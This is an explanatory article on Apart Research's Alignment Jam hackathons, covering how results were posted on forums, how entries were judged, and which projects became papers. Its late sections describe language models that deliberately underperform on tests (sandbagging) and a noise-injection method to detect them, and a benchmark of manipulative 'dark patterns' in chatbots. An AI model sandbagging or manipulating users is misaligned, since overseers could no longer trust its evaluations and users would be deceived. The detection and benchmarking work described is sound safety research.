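# Apart Research's Alignment Jams: publishing weekend AI safety projects as public forum posts

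## What were the Alignment Jams, and how were their results published?

Alignment Jams were weekend hackathons for research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Apart Research, a nonprofit, began running them in autumn 2022. Small teams, many of them new to the field, picked a question on Friday evening, worked on it until Sunday and submitted a short report, often with code. The organisers then chose a few winning entries and summarised them in a results post on two public forums. The series continues in 2026 as Apart Sprints, and some events now draw more than 200 entries.

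Esben Kran founded Apart Research and was its chief executive during the early events. Apart Research called Kran "our previous CEO" in a November 2025 fundraising post, and its *About* page now lists Kran as a board member and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey as chief executive.

The two forums are LessWrong, where much of the informal writing on AI safety appears, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Neither requires peer review. Readers vote posts up or down, established members' votes can count for more, and the net score appears next to the title. Readers can vote for a post without rerunning its code, so a high score shows only that they liked it.

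In peer review, independent researchers assess a paper before a journal, conference or workshop accepts it. A preprint is a paper released before peer review or without it, usually on the server arXiv. A workshop paper goes to a smaller meeting, often attached to a large conference, where reviewing tends to be lighter and unfinished work is welcome. A results post is not a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint or a workshop paper, although some of the work in the posts later appeared in these forms.

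The first Alignment Jam was scheduled to start on 30 September 2022. Apart Research announced it on LessWrong on 12 September in *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), which already used the name "Alignment Jam". In a 2023 funding application, however, Apart dated the first Alignment Jams to November 2022, when the second event took place.

That first weekend was about language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The organisers took up a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now sits on Apart's board, to study such models from the outside, much as a cognitive psychologist studies people. They also wanted to know whether a hackathon could produce real research results, give participants research experience and bring more people into the field. Forum publication was part of the design from the beginning, since the organisers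 promised in advance to write a LessWrong post on the findings.

### One weekend in November 2022

The theme of the second event, held on 11–13 November 2022, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces the outputs it does. Much of this work looks at neurons, the small units in a network that each compute a number from their inputs. A neuron "activates" when that number is high.

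Kran announced the event two weeks ahead in *Join the interpretability research hackathon* (2022). The invitation was aimed at mid-career professionals, but anyone could come, including people who couldn't code. Teams could have one to six members, though the limit had dropped to five by the time of *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* (2023). Each team had to submit a PDF report on its findings and what they meant for AI safety, and could win up to $1,000.

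The event began at six on Friday evening, Central European time, with an introduction and a talk by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. He spent an hour and a half explaining how to analyse the inner workings of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using a software library named EasyTransformer. The organisers also supplied starter code so that teams wouldn't spend the weekend setting up software. Ideally, a newcomer could copy the code, run it with two typed commands, and change it slightly to get an original project.

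Teams began work at half past seven and had until two on Sunday afternoon to submit, leaving four hours for judging before the award ceremony at six. The organisers advertised 48 hours of research, but the submission window on the event page, Alignment Jam (2022), was open for a little over 44. Kran reported that participants in the first event worked only 17 hours on average, or roughly two working days each, and that one won a prize while also attending a retreat.

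147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted something. They worked online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. The organisers counted 25 entries, one more than the event page lists, and gave out $2,200 in prizes. Participants rated one another's work, and Nanda and Kran made the final choice.

### Inside a results post

The results post appeared on LessWrong on 17 November, four days after the event closed. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page credits it to Kran and Nanda, who had also picked the winners.

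It starts with the headline numbers and four one-line findings, one per winner:

- a method that makes it easier to see what a neuron responds to;
- evidence that when researchers disable certain components of a language model, backup components take over, however the researchers do the disabling;
- a flaw in the standard test for a technique that edits facts stored in a model;
- a pilot comparison between a network that plays Connect Four and the game's known perfect strategy.

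These lines contain no hedges except the word "pilot" in the last one. More detail on each winner follows: a title, the team members' names, the team's own abstract (the Connect Four team supplied a slide instead), a comment from Nanda, and a link to the code and report.

Alex Foote's entry on neurons illustrates how the layers differ. The one-line finding describes an algorithm that makes a neuron's activations "much more interpretable", and the abstract explains how it works. Foote's program takes a passage that strongly activates a neuron and removes words one by one until it has the shortest string that still produces a similar response. It then uses BERT, another language model, to swap each remaining word for likely substitutes, and records which swaps keep the neuron active and which switch it off. In the worked example, a neuron in a small eight-layer model scored 2.90 on certain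 fragments of figure-link markup, and 0.05 or less after the program changed key characters.

Nanda commented next, calling it "a really awesome project" but also raising a technical objection. The model processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activity at the fifth word can depend only on the first five. Trimming or swapping words after the point of peak activity therefore reveals nothing about the neuron. That is a fairly serious problem for part of the method, and anyone who read only the one-line findings would have missed it.

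The gap is wider for the Connect Four entry. The team reported on their slide that they had detected human-understandable concepts in the network. Directly below, Nanda liked the idea but wrote that "it doesn't seem like you made much progress". The entry still won, so projects could evidently win for a promising direction as much as for a result.

After the winners, the post lists six other entries in one line each, without comment. One is about why Whisper, a speech-recognition model, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence. The post ends with the participation figures, a short participant survey and an advertisement for future events.

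This results post takes about six minutes to read, by LessWrong's estimate. It has 81 points and no comments, according to LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, which lists posts by and about the organisation. The organisers' other results posts on that page have between 8 and 22 points. Teams could also publish their own longer write-ups, which sometimes reached a much bigger audience. One from February 2023, about a single neuron in the language model GPT-2, has 143 points and 23 comments.

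The format took a couple of attempts to settle. For the first event, which had seven projects by 15 participants, Kran described the projects in the organisers' words in *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022) and included no judges' comments. The numbers in the post's summary, the part every reader sees, are a bit loose. It says a simple change of prompt raised a model's accuracy from about 40% to 80%, a harmless rounding of the 35% and 81% given further down.

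By the AI testing event of December 2022, which had 11 projects by 34 participants, the posts followed a pattern of abstract, comment and link. Apart Research published one joint comment per winner from the two judges, Haydn Belfield and Kran, and withheld one entry because its contents might have helped someone do harm. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* (2024) announced the AI and democracy event for 3–5 May 2024. The later post on that event has separately signed comments from a larger panel, usually two per winner.

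Later posts also took longer to appear. The first took eight days and the second four, but the AI testing post took 15, the AI and democracy post 40, and the post on a June 2024 event about deception in language models about 50.

### Growth, and the end of the results posts

Individual events grew little in the first year and a half. The AI and democracy event had 153 sign-ups, about 60 submitters and 23 entries, almost the same numbers as the interpretability event of November 2022. The series grew because Apart kept holding more events. The table gives Apart's own running totals.

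| Date of figures | Events | Participants | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | over 900 | 168 |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | over 3,500 | not given |
| November 2025 | 45 | over 5,000 | 485 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | over 6,000 | not given |
| October 2026 | over 50 | over 8,700 | over 1,700 |

The first row comes from the 2023 funding application and the third from the November 2025 fundraising post. The mid-2025 figures come from a later funding page by Apart Research, the early 2026 figures from its page advertising local meetups, and the last row from the *About* page.

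These totals are hard to reconcile. Ten events in the two or three months after November 2025 would be far more than the monthly schedule Apart described, so it may have counted differently in different places. The figure of 485 entries seems to come from an earlier impact report, though it appears beside newer participant figures. If so, the rise to 1,700 is less steep than it looks. It is also unclear who counts as a participant. In November 2022, twice as many people signed up as submitted anything, so the total could halve or double depending on the definition.

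Figures for single events are firmer, and they suggest that the events became much larger from late 2025. In November of that year, Apart reported a weekend with over 1,000 participants. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that an event on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew over 500 people and 70 entries. In June 2026, an event for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific had 17 physical sites and 216 entries, according to a local organiser's account, *Running the Bogota hub* (2026). *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), a judge's account of the September 2026 event on AI incidents, gives 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. That is between six and seven times as many sign-ups as in November 2022, and more than nine times as many entries.

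The name changed partway through this growth. Apart still used "Alignment Jam" in its 2023 funding application, but by June 2024 the organisers were using "Apart Research Sprints". Apart now uses "Sprint" and "hackathon" interchangeably on its event pages.

Around the same time, the results posts stopped. The last two by the organisers on LessWrong's list date from June and August 2024, and the 2025 items are write-ups of particular research projects rather than round-ups of an event's winners. The list includes only posts that someone has tagged, so it could have a gap, but two years of missing results posts would be a large one. Apart still used the EA Forum to raise money in November 2025 and to advertise an event in *AIxBio Hackathon* (2026). The forum accounts of the June 2026 event came from people who had run local sites, namely the Bogotá organiser and the AI Safety México team, in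 *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*. Both write mostly about attendance, costs and logistics. The Mexican team names eleven projects but says very little about what any of them found.

Apart still announces winners, and on its *Apart Sprints* page it promises mentorship and help with publication through a fellowship after the weekend. A few entries go on to academic meetings. After the January 2026 event, the top teams were invited to present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month. But there is no longer a single public page where forum readers can find the winning abstracts next to the judges' comments and reply underneath.

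Apart now also asks teams about publication when they submit. On the form for the next event, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December with $8,000 in cash prizes, every team must tick yes or no to "Are you interested in publishing this project?" The form for November's event, Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), has the same compulsory question. Asking teams isn't new, since Kran noted in October 2022 that the first results appeared with permission. But in 2022 the organisers had told participants in advance that the outlet would be LessWrong. Nothing next to the question on the current forms indicates whether "publishing" means a page on Apart's site, a forum post or a paper.

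## How were weekend projects checked before and after posting?

In November 2022, participants did the first round of checking on the Sunday afternoon, right after submitting their own work. On the event page, Alignment Jam (2022), the organisers asked each participant to rate five assigned entries before choosing any others, so that people couldn't rate only their favourites. Participants rated the entries on five criteria, one of which counted double.

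| Criterion | Weight | What raters had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| ML safety | 2 | How well the team argues that the result helps with long-term alignment |
| Interpretability | 1 | Whether the team has a new method or finding in the field |
| Novelty | 1 | Whether the result is new and surprising |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its idea on more than one or two cases |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether others could easily repeat the work, and would expect the same result |

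None of these criteria directly covers whether the result is correct. Reproducibility comes closest, but raters only had to judge whether they expected a result to hold up, and they didn't have to rerun anything.

The organisers reported 1,085 ratings, but each ballot contained five scores, so that is 217 ballots, or about nine per entry. If all of the around 70 people who submitted something had rated five entries each, there would have been about 350 ballots. Voting was open for three and a quarter hours, and the raters were competing for prizes with the teams they rated.

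Neel Nanda and Esben Kran then chose the winners, and they didn't follow the vote very closely. Applying the published weights to the participants' average scores puts the four winners third, fourth, fifth and eighth. The entries from third to seventh place are almost tied, so their order means little. But the participants' favourite scored well above the best-placed winner, 3.8 out of 5 against 3.3, and didn't win. The only explanation in the results post is that it was a tough choice.

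Kran ran the organisation, hosted the event, judged the entries and co-wrote the post announcing the results. Nanda came from outside Apart, but Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists him as a co-host, and he had given the opening talk. He had the expertise to tell a team what was wrong with its method, which the team couldn't learn from an average of nine star ratings.

The next interpretability event, in January 2023, had similar rules. Participants gave entries one to five stars, and the judges used those ratings to help pick the top four (Alignment Jam, 2023). This time Kran also competed. His team's entry, *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kran, Davies and colleagues, 2023), compared a network built by hand to do a small task with one that had learned the same task. Four participants rated the entry, and their scores put it first for both ML safety and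 novelty.

An anonymous judge called the analysis "pretty limited". The team had written that parts of the first three layers of the learned network were redundant. The judge replied, "I don't think this statement is supported?", because the team apparently hadn't tried removing those parts. The entry's page shows no placing from the judges, so being the organiser's own project doesn't seem to have helped it.

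Participants ranked *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* (Lo, 2023) twelfth of 15 entries for ML safety, but the judges placed it third overall. One judge still pointed out that Lo's method had described a neuron too broadly, when the neuron actually responded to the "1" in "Page: 1" in one particular document format. The judge could only have known this by already knowing the neuron or examining it, so at least some of the judging went beyond reading the abstract.

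### The flaw in Foote's winning entry

Nanda objected to Alex Foote's method of trimming texts and swapping words, and two later papers show what came of the objection.

Take the five-word text "Anna drank hot black coffee", and suppose the neuron's activation peaks at the third word, "hot". The model reads from left to right, so at that point it has only the first three words to work with:

activation at word 3 = f(Anna, drank, hot)

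The formula for the activation at "hot" doesn't include "coffee", so replacing "coffee" with "tea" or "gravel" can't change that activation. The program would still record two swaps that kept the neuron active, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron responds to both hot drinks and hot gravel. Replacing "drank" with "wore" is a real test because it could change the activation at "hot".

Foote's published example looks a lot like this. It has five strings with a high activation and four with a low one. The five high strings share their first nine characters, differ only after that, and all score exactly 2.90. The four low strings all depart from those nine characters. The neuron's activation therefore probably peaked somewhere in the shared opening, so Foote learned nothing from the later swaps. The changes near the start were informative, which is why the idea was still worth pursuing.

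Nanda had offered to talk with Foote about building a more robust tool, and Nanda and Kran became co-authors on the follow-up papers. The first, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, April 2023), fixed the flaw. Its program, Neuron to Graph, finds the word where the activation peaks and deletes all the sentences after it, because these "cannot affect neuron activation". It also deletes everything before the peak, then puts earlier words back one at a time until the activation is at least half its original level.

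A few later words from the same sentence can survive this, but the next step makes them harmless. The program blanks out each word in turn and calculates its importance:

importance = 1 − (activation with the word blanked out ÷ original activation)

For a word after the peak, the two activations are equal, so the importance is 1 − 1 = 0. The program only swaps words that matter for the peak, so it leaves that one alone. A longer paper from the following month, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), is cleaner still, since every shortened text now ends at the peak word. (That paper prints the fraction in the importance formula upside down, which would give important words a negative score. The explanation next to it has it the right way round.)

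The papers also added a measure of how well the method predicts a neuron's activations, whereas Foote's weekend entry rested on two case studies. In the papers, the program uses ten texts to build a map of the words that activate a neuron and the words that must come before them. It then predicts where the neuron will activate strongly in ten other texts. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of the real activations with few false alarms.

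In the April paper, Foote and colleagues tested 50 neurons per layer in a small six-layer model. The average F1 was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.42 in the last. In May they ran the program on every neuron in the model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, and the averages were 0.68 and 0.37. For comparison, a simple table of which words had activated each neuron before scored 0.53 and 0.27.

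The method beats a crude alternative but captures the later layers only partly, as Foote and colleagues acknowledge. The test was also fairly easy. The researchers drew all 20 texts for each neuron from those that activate it most strongly, and they had picked a type of model whose neurons are easier to interpret than usual. The results post described an algorithm that makes neurons "much more interpretable", with no mention of layers. That description now looks about right for early layers but too strong for late ones.

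Since Nanda was now a co-author, someone else had to check the work independently. Foote and colleagues published the April paper at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where the reviewers presumably had no connection to the hackathon. This review came about five months after the original entry, whereas Nanda had publicly raised a correct objection within four days of the deadline.

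### Judging 234 entries

Participation in the vote soon fell. At an event in April 2023, nine entries received 32 ballots in total, an average of fewer than four each, even though voting stayed open for more than a week. By 2026 Apart was relying on panels of judges. For the biosecurity event in April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described a panel of more than 40 judges for an expected 100 or more teams. Apart Research's page for the November 2026 event still lists an audience vote, but only at the Los Angeles site, as part of a separate local contest.

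The judging criteria changed too. Kran has advised people running their own hackathons to choose criteria very carefully, because participants use them to decide what to work on. He listed Apart's usual criteria as progress on the event's topic, contribution to AI safety, and quality or reproducibility. For an event on the security of AI agents, judges also had to consider whether the code was available to review.

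Tim Schipper's account of the September 2026 event on AI incidents is the most detailed description of the current judging system. Schipper was assigned eight of the 234 entries to judge. Apart told judges to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. Judges gave each report three scores from 1 to 5, for impact and innovation, for execution, and for presentation. Reproducibility no longer has its own score.

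Schipper thinks the rubric is better than most because it explains what the numbers mean. A 3 is "solid hackathon work", roughly what a competent team can do in a weekend. A 5 is exceptional, and Apart expects at most 5 to 10% of projects to reach it on any one score. The rubric also has a useful rule that teams have to acknowledge their limitations to get a 3 for execution. Schipper applied this literally, so a team that never mentioned what it had failed to show couldn't reach 3, however good the rest was.

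These were his scores before he went back and checked them:

| Score | Mean of all eight | First four reports | Last four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and innovation | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Execution | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Presentation | 2.88 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

The execution score matters most in deciding whether to trust a result, and it is the lowest. Five of the eight entries scored below 3 on it. Schipper thought two of the eight "stood up properly" and called that a normal batch for a weekend event that requires no background in the subject.

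The other finding is about the judge, Schipper, who read seven reports in one long evening and the last one the next day. He wrote a short script to compare the two halves of the pile and found that his presentation scores had risen by 0.75 points without his noticing. He took this as a sign that his standards had slipped.

That may be right, but with four reports in each half, a difference of 0.75 is only three points in total. The later reports could simply have been better written. When Schipper reread the first four, he stood by his view of two and decided he'd been too harsh on the other two, which suggests that some of the drift was real. Still, he was one judge reading eight of 234 reports, so his scores don't show how good the whole batch was or how much other judges drift.

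Reviewing every entry once takes 78 hours at 20 minutes each, or 117 hours at 30 minutes. If each judge takes eight reports, Apart needs about 30 judges. A second review of each entry would double both the hours and the number of judges, but with only one review, a team's score can depend on where its report falls in a judge's reading order.

The judging time per entry may not have changed much. If Nanda and Kran both used the full four hours set aside for judging in 2022, they spent a combined 19 minutes or so on each entry. That was enough for Nanda to find the flaw in Foote's method, but he specialised in that kind of work. In 25 minutes a judge can see whether a claim follows from the evidence in the report, but would struggle to rerun the code as well.

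The feedback has also become less visible. In 2022, Nanda signed his comments, and the results post printed them under the abstracts. Schipper's comments went to the teams without his name. He writes that Apart aims to get feedback to every team, which depends on the assigned judges filing their reviews. If a judge found a flaw like Foote's today, the team would hear about it, but a reader who found the entry online might not.

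### What forum readers added

In principle, posting a project on a public forum brings in more reviewers at no cost. You can check whether that happened by comparing the organisers' results posts with author posts on LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page. The counts below are from May 2026.

| Post | Type | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability event, November 2022 | Results post | 81 | 0 |
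| AI testing event, January 2023 | Results post | 13 | 0 |
| Second interpretability event, April 2023 | Results post | 18 | 0 |
| Deception event, August 2024 | Results post | 20 | 4 |
| A neuron in GPT-2, February 2023 | Author post | 143 | 23 |
| Interpretability challenge, part 1, May 2023 | Author post | 119 | 1 |
| Interpretability challenge, part 2, May 2023 | Author post | 71 | 1 |
| Superposition and dropout, May 2023 | Author post | 21 | 5 |
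| AI models as graders, July 2023 | Author post | 47 | 5 |

The four results posts got four comments in total, and the five author posts got 35. These numbers won't change much now. In May 2024, the November 2022 results post had 81 points and no comments on LessWrong, and the GPT-2 post had 141 points and 22 comments. Two years later, they had gained two points and one comment.

Readers didn't publicly review the results posts. Nobody replied to Nanda's objection to Foote's method or to his doubts about the Connect Four project, and nobody added an objection of their own. In the April 2023 results post, *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps* (Kran and Nanda, 2023), Nanda corrected a winning team's use of a technical term and wrote that only one of the team's tests really convinced him. Nobody responded to that either.

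The EA Forum wasn't much different. Under its copy of *Results from the language model hackathon*, a reader thanked Kran for the write-up and asked what he'd learned about logistics, especially the online meeting space, and he answered in detail. The exchange is useful for anyone planning a hackathon, but it didn't address whether the findings were true.

Author posts did better, though 23 of their 35 comments are on a single post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), which is a longer version of the winning project that Nanda had criticised. One reader noticed that two of its figures seemed inconsistent. In one, a whole layer of the network had an effect of about 1.5, but in the other, the neuron that was supposed to explain most of that effect contributed only about 0.4.

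The figures used different scales. The first showed an absolute difference, and the second showed the share of an effect that the researchers could restore. Miller and Neo apologised for not explaining this and added a clarification to the post. The same reader asked whether a different measure of similarity would have been better, and Miller and Neo defended the one they'd used. Another reader asked which parts of the model feed into the neuron. They had looked at this briefly and shared what they had.

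The readers understood the work, and their questions led to a clearer explanation of the figures but no change in the findings. Some of the comments are the authors' own replies, and one of the longer comments from a reader mostly suggests a follow-up project to look for neurons that become active a few steps before a given word appears.

A post with few comments may still have been checked. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex and Hobbhahn, 2023), the author post with 119 points and one comment, tackles a puzzle in which Stephen Casper asked people to work out the rule used to train a network. Because the puzzle has a right answer, StefanHex and Hobbhahn could describe their solution as confirmed. They also shared a notebook that reproduces all the results, and StefanHex added further tests after the weekend. Most entries have no answer key, so someone has to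 check the method, and in the cases above a judge usually did.

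## Which projects became papers, and what changed on the way?

After the weekend, a promising team can spend four to six weeks in the Studio turning its entry into a research proposal, then four to six months in the Apart Fellowship turning the proposal into a paper. Apart gave these lengths in its November 2025 fundraising post, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025). Before the Studio began in late 2024, teams went straight into the Fellowship, then called Apart Lab. Apart gave the Lab's length as three to six months in an early funding application.

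Apart chooses people for each stage by the research they have produced, and it deliberately keeps the later stages small. It took 45 hackathon participants into the Studio between December 2024 and November 2025, while a single weekend in that period drew over 1,000 people.

Teams have applied to the Studio by writing a blog post. Apart Research gave invited teams 13 to 15 days to expand their entry into a polished post, commented on the draft, and then expected them to publish it, even if they didn't want to continue the project. Public posts therefore returned soon after the organisers stopped writing results posts, but the teams now wrote them.

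Apart wanted a "meaningful improvement" on the entry, such as plainer language, a comparison with the most similar existing research, more samples and an estimate of uncertainty. It also advised teams against trying to improve their method, because they would probably take on too much. That's sensible with a two-week deadline, but a team whose method had a flaw like the one in Foote's could spend that time refining the entry without fixing the flaw.

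Apart Research's *About* page now lists only Sprints and Fellowships as programmes for outside researchers, so the Studio may have closed or become part of the Fellowship. The projects below all began before the Studio existed.

### The Louvre is in Rome

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher wrote one of the four winning entries in November 2022. They studied ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a technique that changes one fact stored in a language model without retraining the whole model. They used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and found that the edit also affected unrelated sentences. After "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

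It isn't hard to see how this could happen. One layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers, W. ROME adds a correction built from two lists of numbers, u and v:

new output = Wx + u(v · x)

The product v · x is large when the input looks like "Louvre", and u pushes the model towards "Rome". The correction has no separate term for the question, so a sentence that merely mentions the Louvre can trigger it.

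The standard test for side effects missed the problem because its prompts didn't mention the subject of the edit. The team proposed a harder test, Specificity+, and predicted that it would expose loud facts, but they hadn't run it at scale. A separate forum investigation, *But is it really in Rome?*, described further limitations of ROME.

The project became a preprint after six months and a peer-reviewed paper after eight. The paper, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the Findings volume of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

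| | Entry, November 2022 | Paper, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing methods | ROME and fine-tuning | ROME, MEMIT and a restricted form of fine-tuning |
| Models | Not named in the abstract | GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
| Evidence of leaks | Example sentences | 21,919 edits from the CounterFact dataset |
| Harder test | Proposed, as Specificity+ | Built and run, as CounterFact+ |
| Logical consequences of an edit | Tried on a few relations | Dropped |
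| Authors | Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson, Hölscher | Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson, Kran, Konstas, Barez |

MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the new fact. Kran, one of the three new authors, had helped choose the entry as a winner. Hölscher appears only in the acknowledgements, and Hoelscher-Obermaier later became Apart's co-director.

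### The harder test

CounterFact is a collection of false statements for researchers to write into a model. One of them gives the French actress Danielle Darrieux English as her mother tongue. To look for side effects, the original test uses "neighbourhood prompts" about other French speakers, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model passes if it still finds "French" more likely than "English". CounterFact+ uses the same prompts but puts the edited statement in front:

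"The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is"

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues took two measures from earlier work and added a third. P and P* are a word's probabilities before and after the edit.

- Neighbourhood Score = the share of prompts for which P*(correct word) > P*(edited word)
- Neighbourhood Magnitude = P*(correct word) − P*(edited word)
- Neighbourhood KL divergence = the sum, over every word w, of P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ P*(w))

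The third measure detects changes to words that the first two don't cover. Suppose the model gives "French" 80%, "English" 10% and "Latin" 10% before an edit, and 50%, 10% and 40% after it. "French" is still more likely than "English", so the prompt passes. The divergence would be zero if nothing had changed, but here it is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.24.

(The divergences in the paper are far too small to fit this formula. For ROME on GPT-J the paper gives 0.000018, but the shift in Neighbourhood Magnitude implies at least 0.026. The researchers probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 entries in the model's vocabulary when they should have added them up. The comparison between methods doesn't change, because every value shrinks by the same factor.)

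These are the Neighbourhood Scores, where higher is better:

| Model and test | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, CounterFact | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, CounterFact+ | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 | – |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
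| GPT-J, CounterFact+ | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because they tend to repeat a word they have just seen, so a fair comparison sets an edited model against an unedited one on the same test. On the old test, GPT-J edited with ROME scores only 4 points below the unedited model, but on CounterFact+ it scores 30 points below. For MEMIT the gap grows from 1 point to 23, and for fine-tuning from 4 to 9.

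So the paper confirmed the team's main claim, extended it to MEMIT, and also confirmed their impression that fine-tuning causes fewer leaks. But earlier research had found fine-tuning worse at carrying an edit over to rephrased questions, so it isn't necessarily the best method.

The claim in the entry's abstract that "any mention" of the Louvre would trigger "Rome" was overstated. After a ROME edit, GPT-J still preferred the correct word in a third of cases, even though every CounterFact+ prompt states the false answer outright and is therefore more leading than the original example, "Louvre is cool". The paper has no large-scale measurement of how often a bare mention is enough to trigger the false answer.

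### What happened to the problem afterwards

The paper left out the part of the entry that tested whether an edit to a model carried over to its logical consequences. When the team edited a model so that Michelle Obama was married to Trump, the edit didn't carry over to the reverse statement, that Trump was married to Michelle Obama. Similarly, an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome didn't change the museum's country to Italy.

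Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Li, Arous and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models* that existing editing methods had limited success with the implications of edited facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines ROME on questions that require combining two facts.

Some of ROME's other failures, in which an edit made the model collapse completely, had a simpler cause. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced them to irregularities in the code, and their repaired version no longer caused these collapses. Loud facts are a different problem, since the model otherwise keeps working.

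CounterFact+ hasn't replaced the old test everywhere. Three years after the warning, *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) both define specificity in the original way, by comparing the correct and edited words on neighbourhood prompts. These are only two papers, so they may not represent the whole field.

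Such tests also can't show much about whether an edit preserved a fact if the model never had that fact. For *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), researchers asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from another common dataset, and only about 33% of the dataset's answers matched the model's own.

### The "an" neuron

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's winning entry from January 2023, *We Discovered An Neuron* (clementneo), was about how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word that follows, which the model hasn't produced yet.

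*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* began with a search for a prompt that reliably led the model to predict "an". In the chosen prompt, someone climbs a pear tree and picks a pear, then climbs an apple tree. The prompt ended right after the second "picked", and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an".

They then ran the lemon sentence again and again, each time copying in the activation of one neuron from the apple sentence. If "gap" is the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a", the effect of a neuron is:

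share recovered = (gap after copying − lemon gap) ÷ (apple gap − lemon gap)

One neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference. Copying the entire layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing overall.

A single pair of sentences could be a fluke, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an". They then looked for similar neurons for other words by comparing each neuron's output with the model's internal representation of each word. This worked for some words, but a neuron they had matched to "though" also predicted "however". They said they didn't know whether a close match measured a neuron's role.

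The later paper addresses a different question and has mostly different authors. Neo, Cohen and Barez released *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) as a preprint 13 months after the hackathon. They asked what activates such neurons, which a forum reader had also wanted to know. They looked at attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. One head, for example, activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as".

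They had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then tested whether it could use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. Some heads had clear roles, but the typical explanation was only slightly better than guessing. Switching off a head lowered the probability of the relevant word, but usually only slightly.

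### Two projects from 2024

At the deception event in June 2024, Cameron Tice and four teammates tried to detect models that hide their abilities during a test. Random changes to a model's internal numbers normally make it perform worse. The team found that a model holding back could temporarily perform better, because the changes disrupted its underperformance before they damaged its abilities. The results post, *Finding Deception in Language Models*, reported success with two models. In a comment on the post, the team said the method also worked on models trained to underperform, but couldn't yet recover their full ability.

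The project became a workshop paper the same year, *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). A fuller version, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024), lists five authors besides the original team and covers eight models. Tice and colleagues presented it in 2025 at the main conference of NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. In one setting, a set of 30 maths problems, they now recovered a model's full score. This was their only case of a model that underperformed without being told or trained to. They don't know whether the method would work if a model learned to underperform during ordinary training.

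JaimeRV writes that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have used the method, but doesn't explain how. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that none of the ten detection methods its staff tried was fully reliable.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Apart's best-known paper, also began at hackathons. It presents a test for "dark patterns", design tricks that manipulate users. Its acknowledgements trace the work to Apart's Sprints, and VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* traces it to a series of hackathons, so it grew out of more than one weekend.

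*Benchmarking dark patterns in LLMs*, an earlier version by Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar, put 392 questions to two models and used the same models to grade the answers. The final paper tests 14 models on 660 prompts and uses three graders, with human experts checking samples. The extra graders were useful because Gemini graded answers from Gemini models more leniently in one category than the other two graders did.

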